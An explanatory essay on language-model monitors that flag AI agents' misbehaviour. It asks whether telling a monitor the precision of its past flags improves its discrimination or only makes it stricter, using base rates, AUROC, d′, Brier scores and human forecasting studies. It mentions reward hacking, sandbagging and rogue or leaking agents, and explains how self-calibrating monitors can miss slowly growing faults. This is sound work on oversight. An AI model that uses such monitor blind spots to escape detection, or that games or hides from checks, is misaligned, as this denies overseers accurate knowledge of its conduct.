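# Can telling a language model monitor its past precision improve its calibration?

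## What a monitor's precision and calibration are

A language model monitor is a language model that reads records of what an AI system or its users have done and flags apparent misbehaviour. Companies use such monitors because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write far more than people can read. When the evaluation group METR investigated a 2026 hack in which a swarm of agents took part, it had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help with the analysis (Hall and Thompson, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026).

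A monitor can miss misbehaviour, and it can flag harmless work. When misbehaviour is rare, most flags may be false even if the monitor is good. One simple remedy is to add a line to the monitor's prompt that gives the share of its past flags that were correct. This might help the monitor distinguish misbehaviour from harmless work, or it might only make the monitor flag less of both. Describing the difference requires several terms, some of which are easy to confuse.

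### From transcript to flag

A monitor's input is usually a task and a record of what an AI did with it. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 3,010 cases, gave each monitor a user's request and either the AI's solution or its trajectory, the step-by-step record of its work. In one format the monitor answered only yes or no. In the other, a monitor that answered yes also had to quote the passage that showed the misbehaviour.

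Some monitors return a confidence score as well as a verdict. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that go wrong partway through a task, had a model judge each action before the agent carried it out. The model gave a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a confidence score, and its first flag counted as its answer for the whole run. A monitor that gives only verdicts can also provide a probability if it judges the same case many times. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee misconduct from the innocent-looking steps before it, did this by counting how often a model's verdict was "malicious". This worked better than asking the model directly for a rating.

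The usual responses to a flag are automated safeguards and human review, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor that read coding agents' tool use and written reasoning after their sessions had ended, and passed suspicious cases to people. By October the company had a longer sequence of steps. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response.

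A monitor raises a flag when its reading reaches a threshold, which is the amount of evidence it requires. If the monitor returns a probability, its operators can choose the threshold, for example by flagging everything rated 50% or more. If it returns only yes or no, the threshold is inside the model, where nobody can see it and a change of prompt may move it. In what follows, a higher threshold always means fewer flags. Some papers use the opposite convention. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the alarm goes off when a score falls below the threshold, so raising the threshold produces more alarms.

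### The measures, on one table

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain misbehaviour, and gives each transcript a 90%, 50% or 10% probability of containing misbehaviour.

| Monitor's stated probability | Bad cases | Harmless cases | All cases | Share truly bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| 50% | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 540 | 550 | 2% |
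| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly bad, here 10%. Suppose the monitor flags every case it rates at 50% or more. It raises 450 flags, of which 90 are correct. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/450, or 20%. Its *recall*, the share of truly bad cases that it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 360/900, or 40%. This rate is easily confused with the "false alarm ratio" that weather services publish, which is one minus precision, or 80% here.

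Raising the threshold to 90% leaves 150 flags, of which 60 are correct. Precision doubles to 40% and the false-alarm rate drops to 10%, but recall falls to 60%. The monitor's rating of each transcript does not change.

*Discrimination*, which stayed the same, is the ability to give bad cases higher scores than harmless ones, whatever the threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the table, with ties counted as half, a bad case rated 90% outscores a random harmless case 95% of the time, one rated 50% does so 75% of the time, and one rated 10% does so 30% of the time. Weighting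 these by the 60, 30 and 10 bad cases at each rating gives an AUROC of 0.825.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. The monitor here is poorly calibrated, since only 40% of the cases it rated at 90% were bad, and only 10% of those it rated at 50%. *Expected calibration error* averages these gaps, weighting each by the share of cases in its row. Here it is 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.08 = 0.24, where zero would be perfect calibration. If the monitor gives finer-grained probabilities, the evaluator has to sort them into bins first, and the choice of bins somewhat affects the result.

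The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all cases, where the outcome is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better, and this monitor scores 0.162. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, though it can be decomposed into parts that treat them separately.

Two other monitors show that the two qualities can vary independently. One rates every transcript at 10%, the base rate, regardless of its contents. The other discriminates exactly as well as the monitor in the table but states 40%, 10% and 2% where that monitor stated 90%, 50% and 10%.

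| Monitor | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 0.825 | 0.24 | 0.162 |
| Same ranking, corrected probabilities | 0.825 | about 0 | 0.073 |
| 10% for every case | 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |

The monitor that always outputs 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't help a reviewer choose which transcripts to read first. It also gets a better Brier score than the original monitor, even though the original can rank most of the bad cases near the top. A monitor's calibration or Brier score can therefore improve without the monitor getting any better at finding misbehaviour.

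Correcting a monitor's probabilities can also do harm if operators leave the threshold at 50%. None of the corrected probabilities reach that threshold, so recall falls from 90% to zero, even though the probabilities are now right and the ranking is as good as before. Anyone who improves a monitor's calibration therefore has to reconsider its threshold.

Real monitors may well need some correction. *PreAct-Bench* found that most of the models it tested gave overconfident ratings bunched toward the extremes of a scale from 0 to 5, while people spread theirs roughly evenly. But it compared the models' ratings with human opinions of unfinished trajectories, not with how the trajectories ended, so this is only weak evidence about calibration in the sense used here.

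### Why rare misbehaviour makes most flags false

Recall and the false-alarm rate each concern one kind of case, so neither changes merely because bad cases become rarer. Precision does, because it mixes the two kinds:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The best all-round detector in the main comparison by Felicia and colleagues was a judge built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested it on 216 coding runs made from incident templates held out of development. It caught 103 of the 108 rogue runs (a recall of 95.4%) and flagged 6 of the 108 clean ones (a false-alarm rate of 5.6%). Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was about 94% on this evenly split set.

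Few workplaces have rogue agents in half of their runs, so the researchers used the two rates to estimate precision at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger test collection. In 10,000 runs at that rate, 810 are rogue and the judge catches about 773. It also flags about 515 of the 9,190 clean runs, so its precision is 60%.

Suppose the base rate is 0.5%, which is not extreme. The same 10,000 runs then contain 50 rogue ones. The judge still catches 95.4% of the rogue runs, about 48, and still flags 5.6% of the clean ones, about 557. That makes 605 flags with a precision of only 8%, because there are now 199 clean runs for every rogue one. Catching all 50 rogue runs would still leave precision at about 8%. Raising it back to 60% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%.

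These projections are fragile because they rest on only six false alarms. On a larger set of 1,278 paired runs, the same judge had a recall of only 62% and a false-alarm rate of 36.4%, which would mean a precision of about 13% at a base rate of 8.1%. Felicia and colleagues think the clean runs in that set were artificially hard for the judge because they came from the templates used in development. They may be right, but a monitor's false-alarm rate depends on which harmless cases it is given, so a figure from one workplace may not hold in another.

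Models also differ in how they balance false alarms against misses. On the 216 runs, o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, flagged only one clean run but missed 12% of the rogue ones. At a base rate of 0.5%, its precision would be about a third, four times that of the GPT-4.1-mini judge. The researchers attribute the difference to caution, saying that o4-mini flags a run only when it is highly confident. That may be right, but the two models could also differ in discrimination. One pair of rates per model is not enough to tell which explanation is correct without further assumptions, such as those behind d′, a measure from signal detection theory.

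The same tension turns up elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that across 22 models a lower rate of misses tended to go with a higher false-alarm rate. When *PreAct-Bench* adjusted its results to a base rate of 8%, every flag from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was correct, but the model missed 31% of the unethical trajectories. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, missed only 14%, and about two thirds of its flags were false. (The 8% is the share of malicious requests among users' queries, which the benchmark's makers borrowed as the nearest stand-in for misbehaviour by models.)

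How much this matters depends on what the monitor is used for. Hall and Thompson had newer models audit transcripts that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding an ability on purpose). They judged the models very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough for work that requires catching nearly every case.

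### The precision note

Suppose the operators of the GPT-4.1-mini judge, working at that base rate of 0.5%, have grown tired of false alarms. They might add this to its prompt:

> Human reviewers have checked the last 605 cases you flagged. They confirmed misbehaviour in 48 of them. About 8% of your flags were correct.

A sentence of this kind is a *precision note*. A precision note could also be a table with a row for each level of stated probability, like the last column of the first table above, which would carry much more information. Operators report precision because it is the figure they have. Reviewers open the cases that the monitor flags, so they learn which flags were wrong. They seldom open the rest, and they cannot know the recall unless they search those cases or plant bad ones on purpose.

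The optimistic prediction is that the note improves discrimination. If the monitor is told that most of its flags were false, it might look harder for innocent explanations and stop treating every script that reads a password file as theft, for example. Scores would then fall more for harmless cases than for bad ones. AUROC would rise, and the monitor would catch more bad cases at the same false-alarm rate.

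The rival prediction is that the monitor will make fewer real catches as well as fewer false alarms, without getting better at telling the cases apart. It might lower all its probabilities or require more evidence before flagging a case. When the hypothetical monitor's threshold rose from 50% to 90% in the example above, its precision doubled and three quarters of its false alarms disappeared, but it also lost a third of its real catches, and its AUROC stayed at 0.825. Operators who saw the same change after adding the note, and tracked only precision, would think the note had worked. Most of the evidence on which prediction is right is indirect and comes from human forecasters, warning services and language models doing related tasks.

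## What one precision figure can tell a monitor, in theory

A precision note of the simplest kind gives a monitor one number, and three quantities produce that number. With p for the base rate, H for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, the formula for precision becomes

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The ratio of correct flags to false ones is simpler still:

correct flags / false flags = [p / (1 − p)] × [H / F]

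The first factor depends on how common misbehaviour is, and the second on the monitor. A monitor given only the product cannot work out either factor. The table shows three monitors that each read 10,000 cases and have the same precision for different reasons.

| Main reason for low precision | Bad cases | Caught | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
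| Misbehaviour is rare | 10 | 9 | 81 | 90% | 0.8% | 10% |
| The evidence is weak | 500 | 300 | 2,700 | 60% | 28% | 10% |
| The threshold is low | 500 | 490 | 4,410 | 98% | 46% | 10% |

The operators of all three monitors would write the same note: "10% of your past flags were correct." Where misbehaviour is rare, the monitor is already excellent and should probably carry on as before, unless 90 flags are too many to review. Where the evidence is weak, flagging less achieves little. Under the bell-curve model described below, the monitor would have to give up 200 of its 300 catches to raise its precision to 18%, so it needs better evidence or a better way to interpret it. Only the monitor with the low threshold has an easy remedy. By raising its threshold, it could avoid about 3,060 of its 4,410 false alarms while losing only 61 of its 490 catches.

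The figure tells a monitor especially little about its recall. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by attackers. A detector that caught every attack would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting its recall to 70% would lower precision only from 66% to 58%, because the other 999,980 records would still produce about 10 false alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, wrote that the field still had no clear idea how low its false-alarm rate needed to be.

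Precision can also rank monitors in the wrong order. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared a filter with two language model monitors on 4,200 decisions, 503 of which were violations. The filter had higher precision (0.98, against 0.72 and 0.74 for the monitors) but lower AUROC (0.90, against 0.96).

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

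Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, has one measure for discrimination and another for the threshold. In its simplest version every case gives the observer some amount of evidence. The amounts for harmless cases form one bell curve and those for bad cases form another of equal width, further up the scale. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"). The position of the threshold, relative to the midpoint between the centres, is c, the criterion. Both follow from recall and the false-alarm rate:

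d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher c means fewer flags. In the table above, d′ is 3.7 and c is 0.6 where misbehaviour is rare, d′ is 0.8 and c is 0.2 where the evidence is weak, and d′ is 2.1 and c is −1.0 where the threshold is low.

Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0 reads 10,000 cases, of which 200 are bad. It catches about 168 of the bad cases and raises 1,555 false alarms, so its precision is 10%. Its operators add a precision note, and false alarms fall to 223. Two different changes in the monitor could cause that fall.

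| | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Precision | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the note | 168 | 1,555 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| After: stricter threshold | 100 | 223 | 31% | 2 | 1 |
| After: better discrimination, same recall | 168 | 223 | 43% | 3 | 0.5 |

Both changes remove 1,332 false alarms. They differ only in that the stricter threshold misses 68 bad cases the monitor used to catch. Precision and c rise in both rows, so neither measure shows which change took place. Evaluators also need d′ or a comparison at equal false-alarm rates, like the one in the table. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) makes that comparison by adjusting each monitor's threshold until all of them flag the same number of harmless items, since any monitor can catch more by flagging more.

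If the bell-curve model holds, a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. But a high AUROC does not guarantee good results at the threshold in use. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined a model's internal activity with its visible behaviour had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught only 64% of the bad cases when its threshold was set to keep the false-alarm rate within 5%.

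The model's assumption that the two curves are equally wide also matters. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted bell curves to three small language models' confidence in their answers to factual questions, and the widths were unequal in all 42 conditions. The curve for wrong answers was typically between half and four fifths as wide as the one for right answers. Suppose a monitor's curve for harmless cases is likewise 0.6 times as wide as its curve for bad ones. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate drops from 16% to 2.3% would then lower recall from 84% to 66%. The formula would give a d′ of 2.4 instead of 2, although only the threshold had changed. An evaluator with a single pair of rates before and after the note could mistake this for better discrimination. An evaluator with the monitor's scores could avoid this mistake by comparing results at many thresholds.

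Context can shift a language model's threshold without any instruction to change it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check mathematical solutions. For some checks, the context included an earlier exchange in which the model had audited and then repaired a different solution. Compared with unrelated text of the same length, this exchange lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and wording.

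To find out why, they ran the same conditions on solutions with known errors. In all 15 combinations, c moved toward fewer flags than with no earlier exchange, and 13 of these changes survived a correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ survived the correction, but the test for d′ was weaker. When the errors in the two rates are independent, the uncertainty in d′ is exactly twice that in c, so the test could have missed a modest gain. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had also selected the three models because framing affected their false-alarm rates, and in one of the two models they excluded, the effect ran the other way. The exchange contained no precision figure, so the experiment is only an analogy for the note. They warn that a measure based only on flagged items would have shown an improvement, and that warning applies to the note too.

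### Better probabilities, same ranking

A monitor could also respond to a note by lowering its stated probabilities. The natural scale for this is log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how a probability should change when the base rate changes but bad cases and harmless cases each look the same as before. In log-odds the correction is the same for every case:

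new log-odds = old log-odds + log[b′ / (1 − b′)] − log[b / (1 − b)]

where b is the old base rate and b′ the new one.

In the earlier example, the monitor rated each of 1,000 transcripts as 90%, 50% or 10% likely to be bad. Its average rating was 34%, but only 10% of the transcripts were bad. Suppose it had rated them as if half of all transcripts were bad. Correcting the base rate from 50% to 10% divides each transcript's odds of being bad by nine, which subtracts about 2.2 from its log-odds. The ratings become 50%, 10% and 1.2%. The average rating falls to 11%, and expected calibration error drops from 0.24 to 0.02. AUROC stays at 0.825 because the ranking of the transcripts doesn't change.

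Elkan's correction requires the base rate, which a precision note does not contain. But the monitor could get almost the same result by lowering its ratings until the average for flagged transcripts matched the reported precision. When it flagged everything rated at 50% or more, the flagged transcripts had an average rating of 63%, but only 20% of them were bad. Dividing the odds by nine would lower that average to 23%, close to the actual rate, without the monitor rereading any transcripts. If the cutoff stayed at 50%, though, recall would drop from 90% to 60%, because dividing every transcript's odds by the same number has the same effect on flagging as raising the cutoff.

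The Brier score would reward the change generously. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, split the score into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term is the score for always stating the base rate p. It equals p(1 − p) and does not depend on the monitor. The other two terms require recalibrating the forecasts as well as possible without reversing the order of any two. Miscalibration is how much this recalibration improves the score, and discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant base-rate forecast.

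| Monitor | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.0892 | 0.0172 | 0.0900 | 0.1620 |
| All odds divided by nine | 0.0015 | 0.0172 | 0.0900 | 0.0743 |

The score falls by more than half, and all of the fall is in miscalibration.

The split in this table is easy to compute because there are only three ratings and the share of bad cases rises from each rating to the next. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that, under those conditions, the terms equal those of the classical decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. With finer-grained probabilities, the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted rain forecasts for one season in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different calibration diagrams with 9,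 10 and 11 bins. Their own method uses the ordering of the data to determine the bins.

### When fewer flags are the right answer

A monitor that only becomes stricter may still be doing what its operators need. That depends on costs. Suppose a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, and a case has probability q of being bad. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of qM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q)A. Flagging is cheaper when

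q > A / (A + M)

This is a simple form of a rule Elkan derived, which also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should flag every case with more than a 10% chance of being bad.

The rule applies to each case separately, whereas precision is an average over all the flags. In the example with 10,000 cases, the original threshold lay at the midpoint between the curves, where the evidence is equally likely to come from a good case or a bad one. A case at that point therefore has the base-rate 2% chance of being bad, even though 10% of all flags were correct. Flagging such cases makes sense if a miss does as much harm as 49 false alarms. The stricter threshold flags cases from about 13% upward, which makes sense if a miss does as much harm as 6.6 false alarms. If these two thresholds were the only options, the stricter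 one would be better whenever a miss did less harm than about 19.5 false alarms, since it misses 68 more bad cases but raises 1,332 fewer false alarms.

A precision figure can therefore show that the threshold is too low, but it can't rule that out. If precision is below A/(A + M), the flags as a group do more harm than they prevent, so the threshold is too low. If precision is above that level, the threshold may still be too low, because the weakest flags can do more harm than good even when the average flag is worth raising.

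How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a monitor raises a flag. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) inserted a statement of low confidence into language models' unfinished solutions to maths problems. This helped the models recover after a real mistake, but it made some of them abandon good work after a sound step. Theron calculated how precise a monitor would have to be for such interventions to do more good than harm. When the models were also instructed to recheck their work at low confidence, the required precision ranged from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral-7B. On these figures, a precision of 50% would be more than enough for Phi-4 but far too low for Mistral-7B, though the Phi-4 figure is uncertain because its losses on sound steps could have been due to chance.

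Something similar applies to agents. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe of a model's internal activity on agents that might leak information. Only 24% of the calls the probe flagged were real leaks. That precision may be tolerable if a flag only sends the call for a second look. The paper recommends a stricter threshold for halting an agent. At that threshold, the probe flagged only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the time of the first leak.

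Reviewers' time is also limited, but this justifies a stricter threshold mainly for monitors that answer only yes or no. Suppose reviewers can open only 323 flags. If they pick at random from the 1,723 that the original threshold produces, they will find about 32 bad cases. The stricter threshold produces exactly 323 flags, with 100 bad cases among them. But if the monitor scores each case, reviewers can keep the original threshold, read the 323 highest-scoring flags and find the same 100, with the rest still available if they have time. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson suspected that most operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false, but he inferred this from research on industrial plants because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

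In the experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, greater leniency was probably an improvement. They examined 50 of one model's false alarms by hand and found that 41 were plainly wrong, including some in which the model conceded that a calculation was correct but flagged it anyway. With the earlier exchange in context, the three models' false-alarm rates fell by 2.8 to 6.5 percentage points under the main wording, while the share of faulty solutions they caught fell by only 0.3 to 1.6 points.

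### How a note could improve discrimination

An overall precision figure is the same for every transcript, so it cannot show directly which ones are bad. If a monitor already weighs all the evidence in a transcript correctly, the figure can only raise or lower its probabilities together. To get better at telling bad transcripts from good ones, the monitor has to weigh the evidence differently or find more of it.

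A note that breaks precision down by type of flag could help a monitor weigh its flags, because precision can differ greatly between types. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured a classifier that sorted reports of AI incidents into categories, and its precision ranged from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst. A monitor might have 1,000 past flags, all with the same score: 500 for tampering with tests, of which 200 were correct, and 500 for reading password files, of which 10 were correct. The overall precision of 21% gives no reason to treat the two types differently, but the separate figures of 40% and 2% do. Ranking every tampering flag above every password flag would raise the AUROC among flagged cases from 0.5 to 0.79. However, a few lines of ordinary code could apply the same reordering after the monitor had finished,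 so the note would have to do better than that to be worth including in the prompt.

A monitor can infer something about the precision of each type of flag from its overall precision if it knows what it usually flags. Suppose 90 of its last 100 flags were for reading password files, 10 were for tampering with tests, and 8 of the 100 were correct. At most 8 of the 90 password flags, or about 9%, can have been correct, while up to 80% of the tampering flags could have been. The monitor could reasonably trust the password evidence less and treat other evidence as before. But a monitor that reads each transcript with no memory of earlier ones does not know its own mix of flags.

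A low precision figure might also prompt the monitor to read more closely, which may well reduce false alarms. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let two of their models reason before answering, false-alarm rates fell from 18.5% to 6.3% and from 23.2% to 5.9%. They describe the models as much better auditors with reasoning on, although a false-alarm rate alone cannot establish that. A note about past precision could have a similar effect only if it made the monitor check more than it otherwise would.

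A description of the monitor's mistakes would help it most directly, for example "most of your false flags were backup scripts that read password files." *PromptOps* (2026) proposes something similar for language models that grade other models' outputs. Its system stores past inputs, the judge's evaluations and people's feedback on them, and periodically uses this history to rewrite the judge's prompt. Because the history includes the mistakes themselves, it is far more informative than a percentage. However, a monitor that has learned to ignore backup scripts may also miss a theft that looks like one.

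Discrimination could also get worse. When Cacioli gave two models a system prompt that encouraged caution, their thresholds barely moved, the models refused to answer 8% to 11% of questions, and their sensitivity fell slightly. The measured effects of stated base rates are a separate question, but this result is a reason not to assume that a prompt simply shifts the threshold.

### When the figure is wrong

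The discussion so far has assumed that the precision figure is accurate, but in practice it is often based on few reviewed flags. If reviewers have checked 44 flags and confirmed 4, the note will give a precision of 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. A perfect record is also uncertain. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge raised no false alarms on clean runs, yet the confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extended to 4%. If 5% of runs were faulty and the judge caught all of them, a false-alarm rate of 4% would mean a precision of only 57%.

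Small samples are a bigger problem in a note that lists precision by type, because some types may have almost no reviewed flags. In the study of incident reports, all 323 precision checks came from security incidents and none from incidents that involved harm by AI. For that second group, the study's statistical model started by treating every precision from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of 50%. That is a sensible way to represent ignorance in a statistical model, but "50% of your flags were correct" would be misleading in a prompt. It would be better to write "No flags of this type have been checked."

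The reviewers' verdicts may also be wrong or debatable. Of the 50 false alarms that Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined, 8 were defensible under a stricter reading and one pointed to a probable mistake in the benchmark's answers. If reviewers open the highest-scoring flags first, precision will tend to be higher among the flags they have read than among all flags.

A precision figure can also go out of date. Suppose the monitor with 10% precision keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate, but a new version of the agent misbehaves in 0.5% of cases instead of 2%. The monitor's precision drops to 2.6%. If the new version misbehaves in 8% of cases, precision rises to 32%. Either way, the old 10% figure would be badly wrong. A monitor's false-alarm rate can change as well. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, a threshold should have flagged about 5% of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak, but on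 new test episodes it flagged 29% of them.

The note itself can make the precision figure outdated. If the note makes the monitor stricter, precision may rise from 10% to 31% while the prompt still contains the 10% figure. Evaluators and anyone deciding how often to update the figure should treat it as a description of the monitor before it received the note.

### A monitor that keeps adjusting to its own record

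Updating the note regularly creates a feedback loop. Suppose the monitor flags less whenever the note reports a precision well below 100%. In the example with 10,000 cases, it begins with 168 catches and a precision of 10%. After one update it has 100 catches and a precision of 31%. After another it might have 50 catches, 37 false alarms and a precision of 58%. Precision rises with each update, but recall falls from 84% to 50% and then to 25%. The loop can also make mistakes permanent. If the monitor stops flagging a certain type of behaviour, reviewers stop seeing examples of it, and no later note can show that the behaviour has become dangerous.

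*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) works out exactly what a related kind of loop can hide. The monitors in this analysis "self-calibrate" by adjusting their thresholds to keep the share of cases that trigger an alarm constant. They receive no verdicts on their alarms. With a target of 10%, for instance, the threshold might rise by 0.045 after each case that triggers an alarm and fall by 0.005 after each case that doesn't. These changes balance when one case in ten triggers an alarm, regardless of what is being monitored.

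A sudden, lasting fault pushes the scores up and sets off a burst of alarms, but each alarm raises the threshold until it catches up with the scores. With these settings, a permanent jump of three standard deviations produced exactly 60 extra alarms in every simulated run. The alarm rate then returned to 10%, although the fault was still there. A slow fault is harder to notice. A fault that grew by 0.0005 standard deviations per step raised the alarm rate from 10% to 11%, and the rate would have stayed at 11% however large the fault became. In one illustration, a fault that built up gradually to eight standard deviations never raised the alarm rate above 14%, while a sudden fault of four standard deviations raised it to 26%.

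Better analysis of the scores cannot fully solve this, because some harmless drift looks the same as a fault. Suppose a monitor has to tolerate harmless drift in either direction up to a certain speed. If scores rise at that speed, the cause could be harmless upward drift, or harmless downward drift at that speed combined with a fault that raises scores twice as fast. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule can detect the fault more often than it raises false alarms on the harmless drift.

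These exact results do not carry over to a precision note, because reviewers' verdicts supply information that Atarmla's monitors lack. If misbehaviour slowly became more common, a monitor that held its alarm rate constant would keep flagging the same share of cases. The figure in a precision note would correctly rise, since more of the flags would be right. But a precision note can mislead the monitor when misbehaviour slowly becomes harder to see. Suppose the d′ of the monitor in the example falls from 2 to 1.5 while its false-alarm rate stays the same. It now catches 138 bad cases instead of 168, and its precision slips from 10% to 8%. The updated note pushes it to flag less, even though it is already missing more bad cases. A slight increase in suspicious-looking but harmless work would lower precision by the same amount, and nobody could tell from the reviewed flags alone which of the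 two had happened.

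## Experiments that gave human forecasters feedback on their accuracy

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have tried to improve people's probability estimates by giving them feedback on their accuracy. Several experiments measured calibration and discrimination separately, so they can show which of the two the feedback changed. In most of them, people rated how sure they were of their own answers, a task that differs in important ways from flagging rare misbehaviour.

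### Three kinds of feedback

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, distinguished three kinds of feedback. *Outcome feedback* tells someone whether a particular judgement was correct. *Performance feedback* describes how accurate their judgements are in general. *Environmental feedback* is information about the thing they are trying to predict. Each kind has a counterpart in a monitor's prompt:

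| Feedback | What a doctor might learn | What a monitor's prompt might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | This patient did have pneumonia | A list of past flags with the reviewers' verdicts |
| Performance | You are overconfident when you diagnose pneumonia | "9% of your past flags were correct" |
| Environmental | A high fever is associated with pneumonia | "Backup scripts often read password files" |

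The precision note is a sparse form of performance feedback. People in these experiments usually learned how often they had been right at each level of confidence, or how their average confidence compared with their accuracy, and some went through the results with a researcher. A simple precision note gives one number and no advice. A note that lists precision by type of flag is also partly environmental feedback, because it shows which kinds of evidence tend to accompany real misbehaviour.

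Stone and Opel expected performance feedback to improve calibration but not discrimination, since an overall figure carries no information about any particular event.

### Feedback that lowered confidence

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After every session, people received a graph of their calibration and several summary scores, and discussed these with a researcher for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost entirely after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. According to Stone and Opel's review, discrimination did not improve.

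In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people forecast the winners of 55 college football games in each of four sessions, and received feedback before each of the last three. Some received feedback on their calibration and others on their "resolution", which is another name for discrimination. Calibration feedback improved calibration, with all of the improvement coming between the second and third sessions. Resolution feedback had very little effect, much the same as giving people only the results of the games, and the people who received it did not get better at discriminating.

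People in both of these groups also began to use fewer probabilities, and switched from two-digit figures to one-digit ones. But every group in the experiment received feedback, so practice alone could explain any change that all the groups shared.

Stone and Opel then compared performance and environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, half hard to date and half easy, and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The students spent the next 45 minutes in one of three groups before judging 100 new slides. In the performance group, each student received a calibration graph and a few minutes of individual advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. The environmental group heard a lecture on the typical features of each period and took notes they could use later. The third group did an unrelated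 task.

The table gives the results before and after feedback. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. The discrimination index is the discrimination term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, and higher is better.

| Slides | Feedback | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination index | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Performance | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
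| Hard | Environmental | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard | None | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy | Performance | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Easy | Environmental | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
| Easy | None | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

On the hard slides, performance feedback cut overconfidence by about 8 points, compared with 2 points in the group without feedback, a difference that was only just statistically significant. On the easy slides, the reduction was not reliably larger than in the group without feedback, and it left the students slightly underconfident. Discrimination improved no more than it did without feedback on either set. A small gain could have gone undetected with 29 students in the performance group, but the differences in discrimination favored the group without feedback on both sets.

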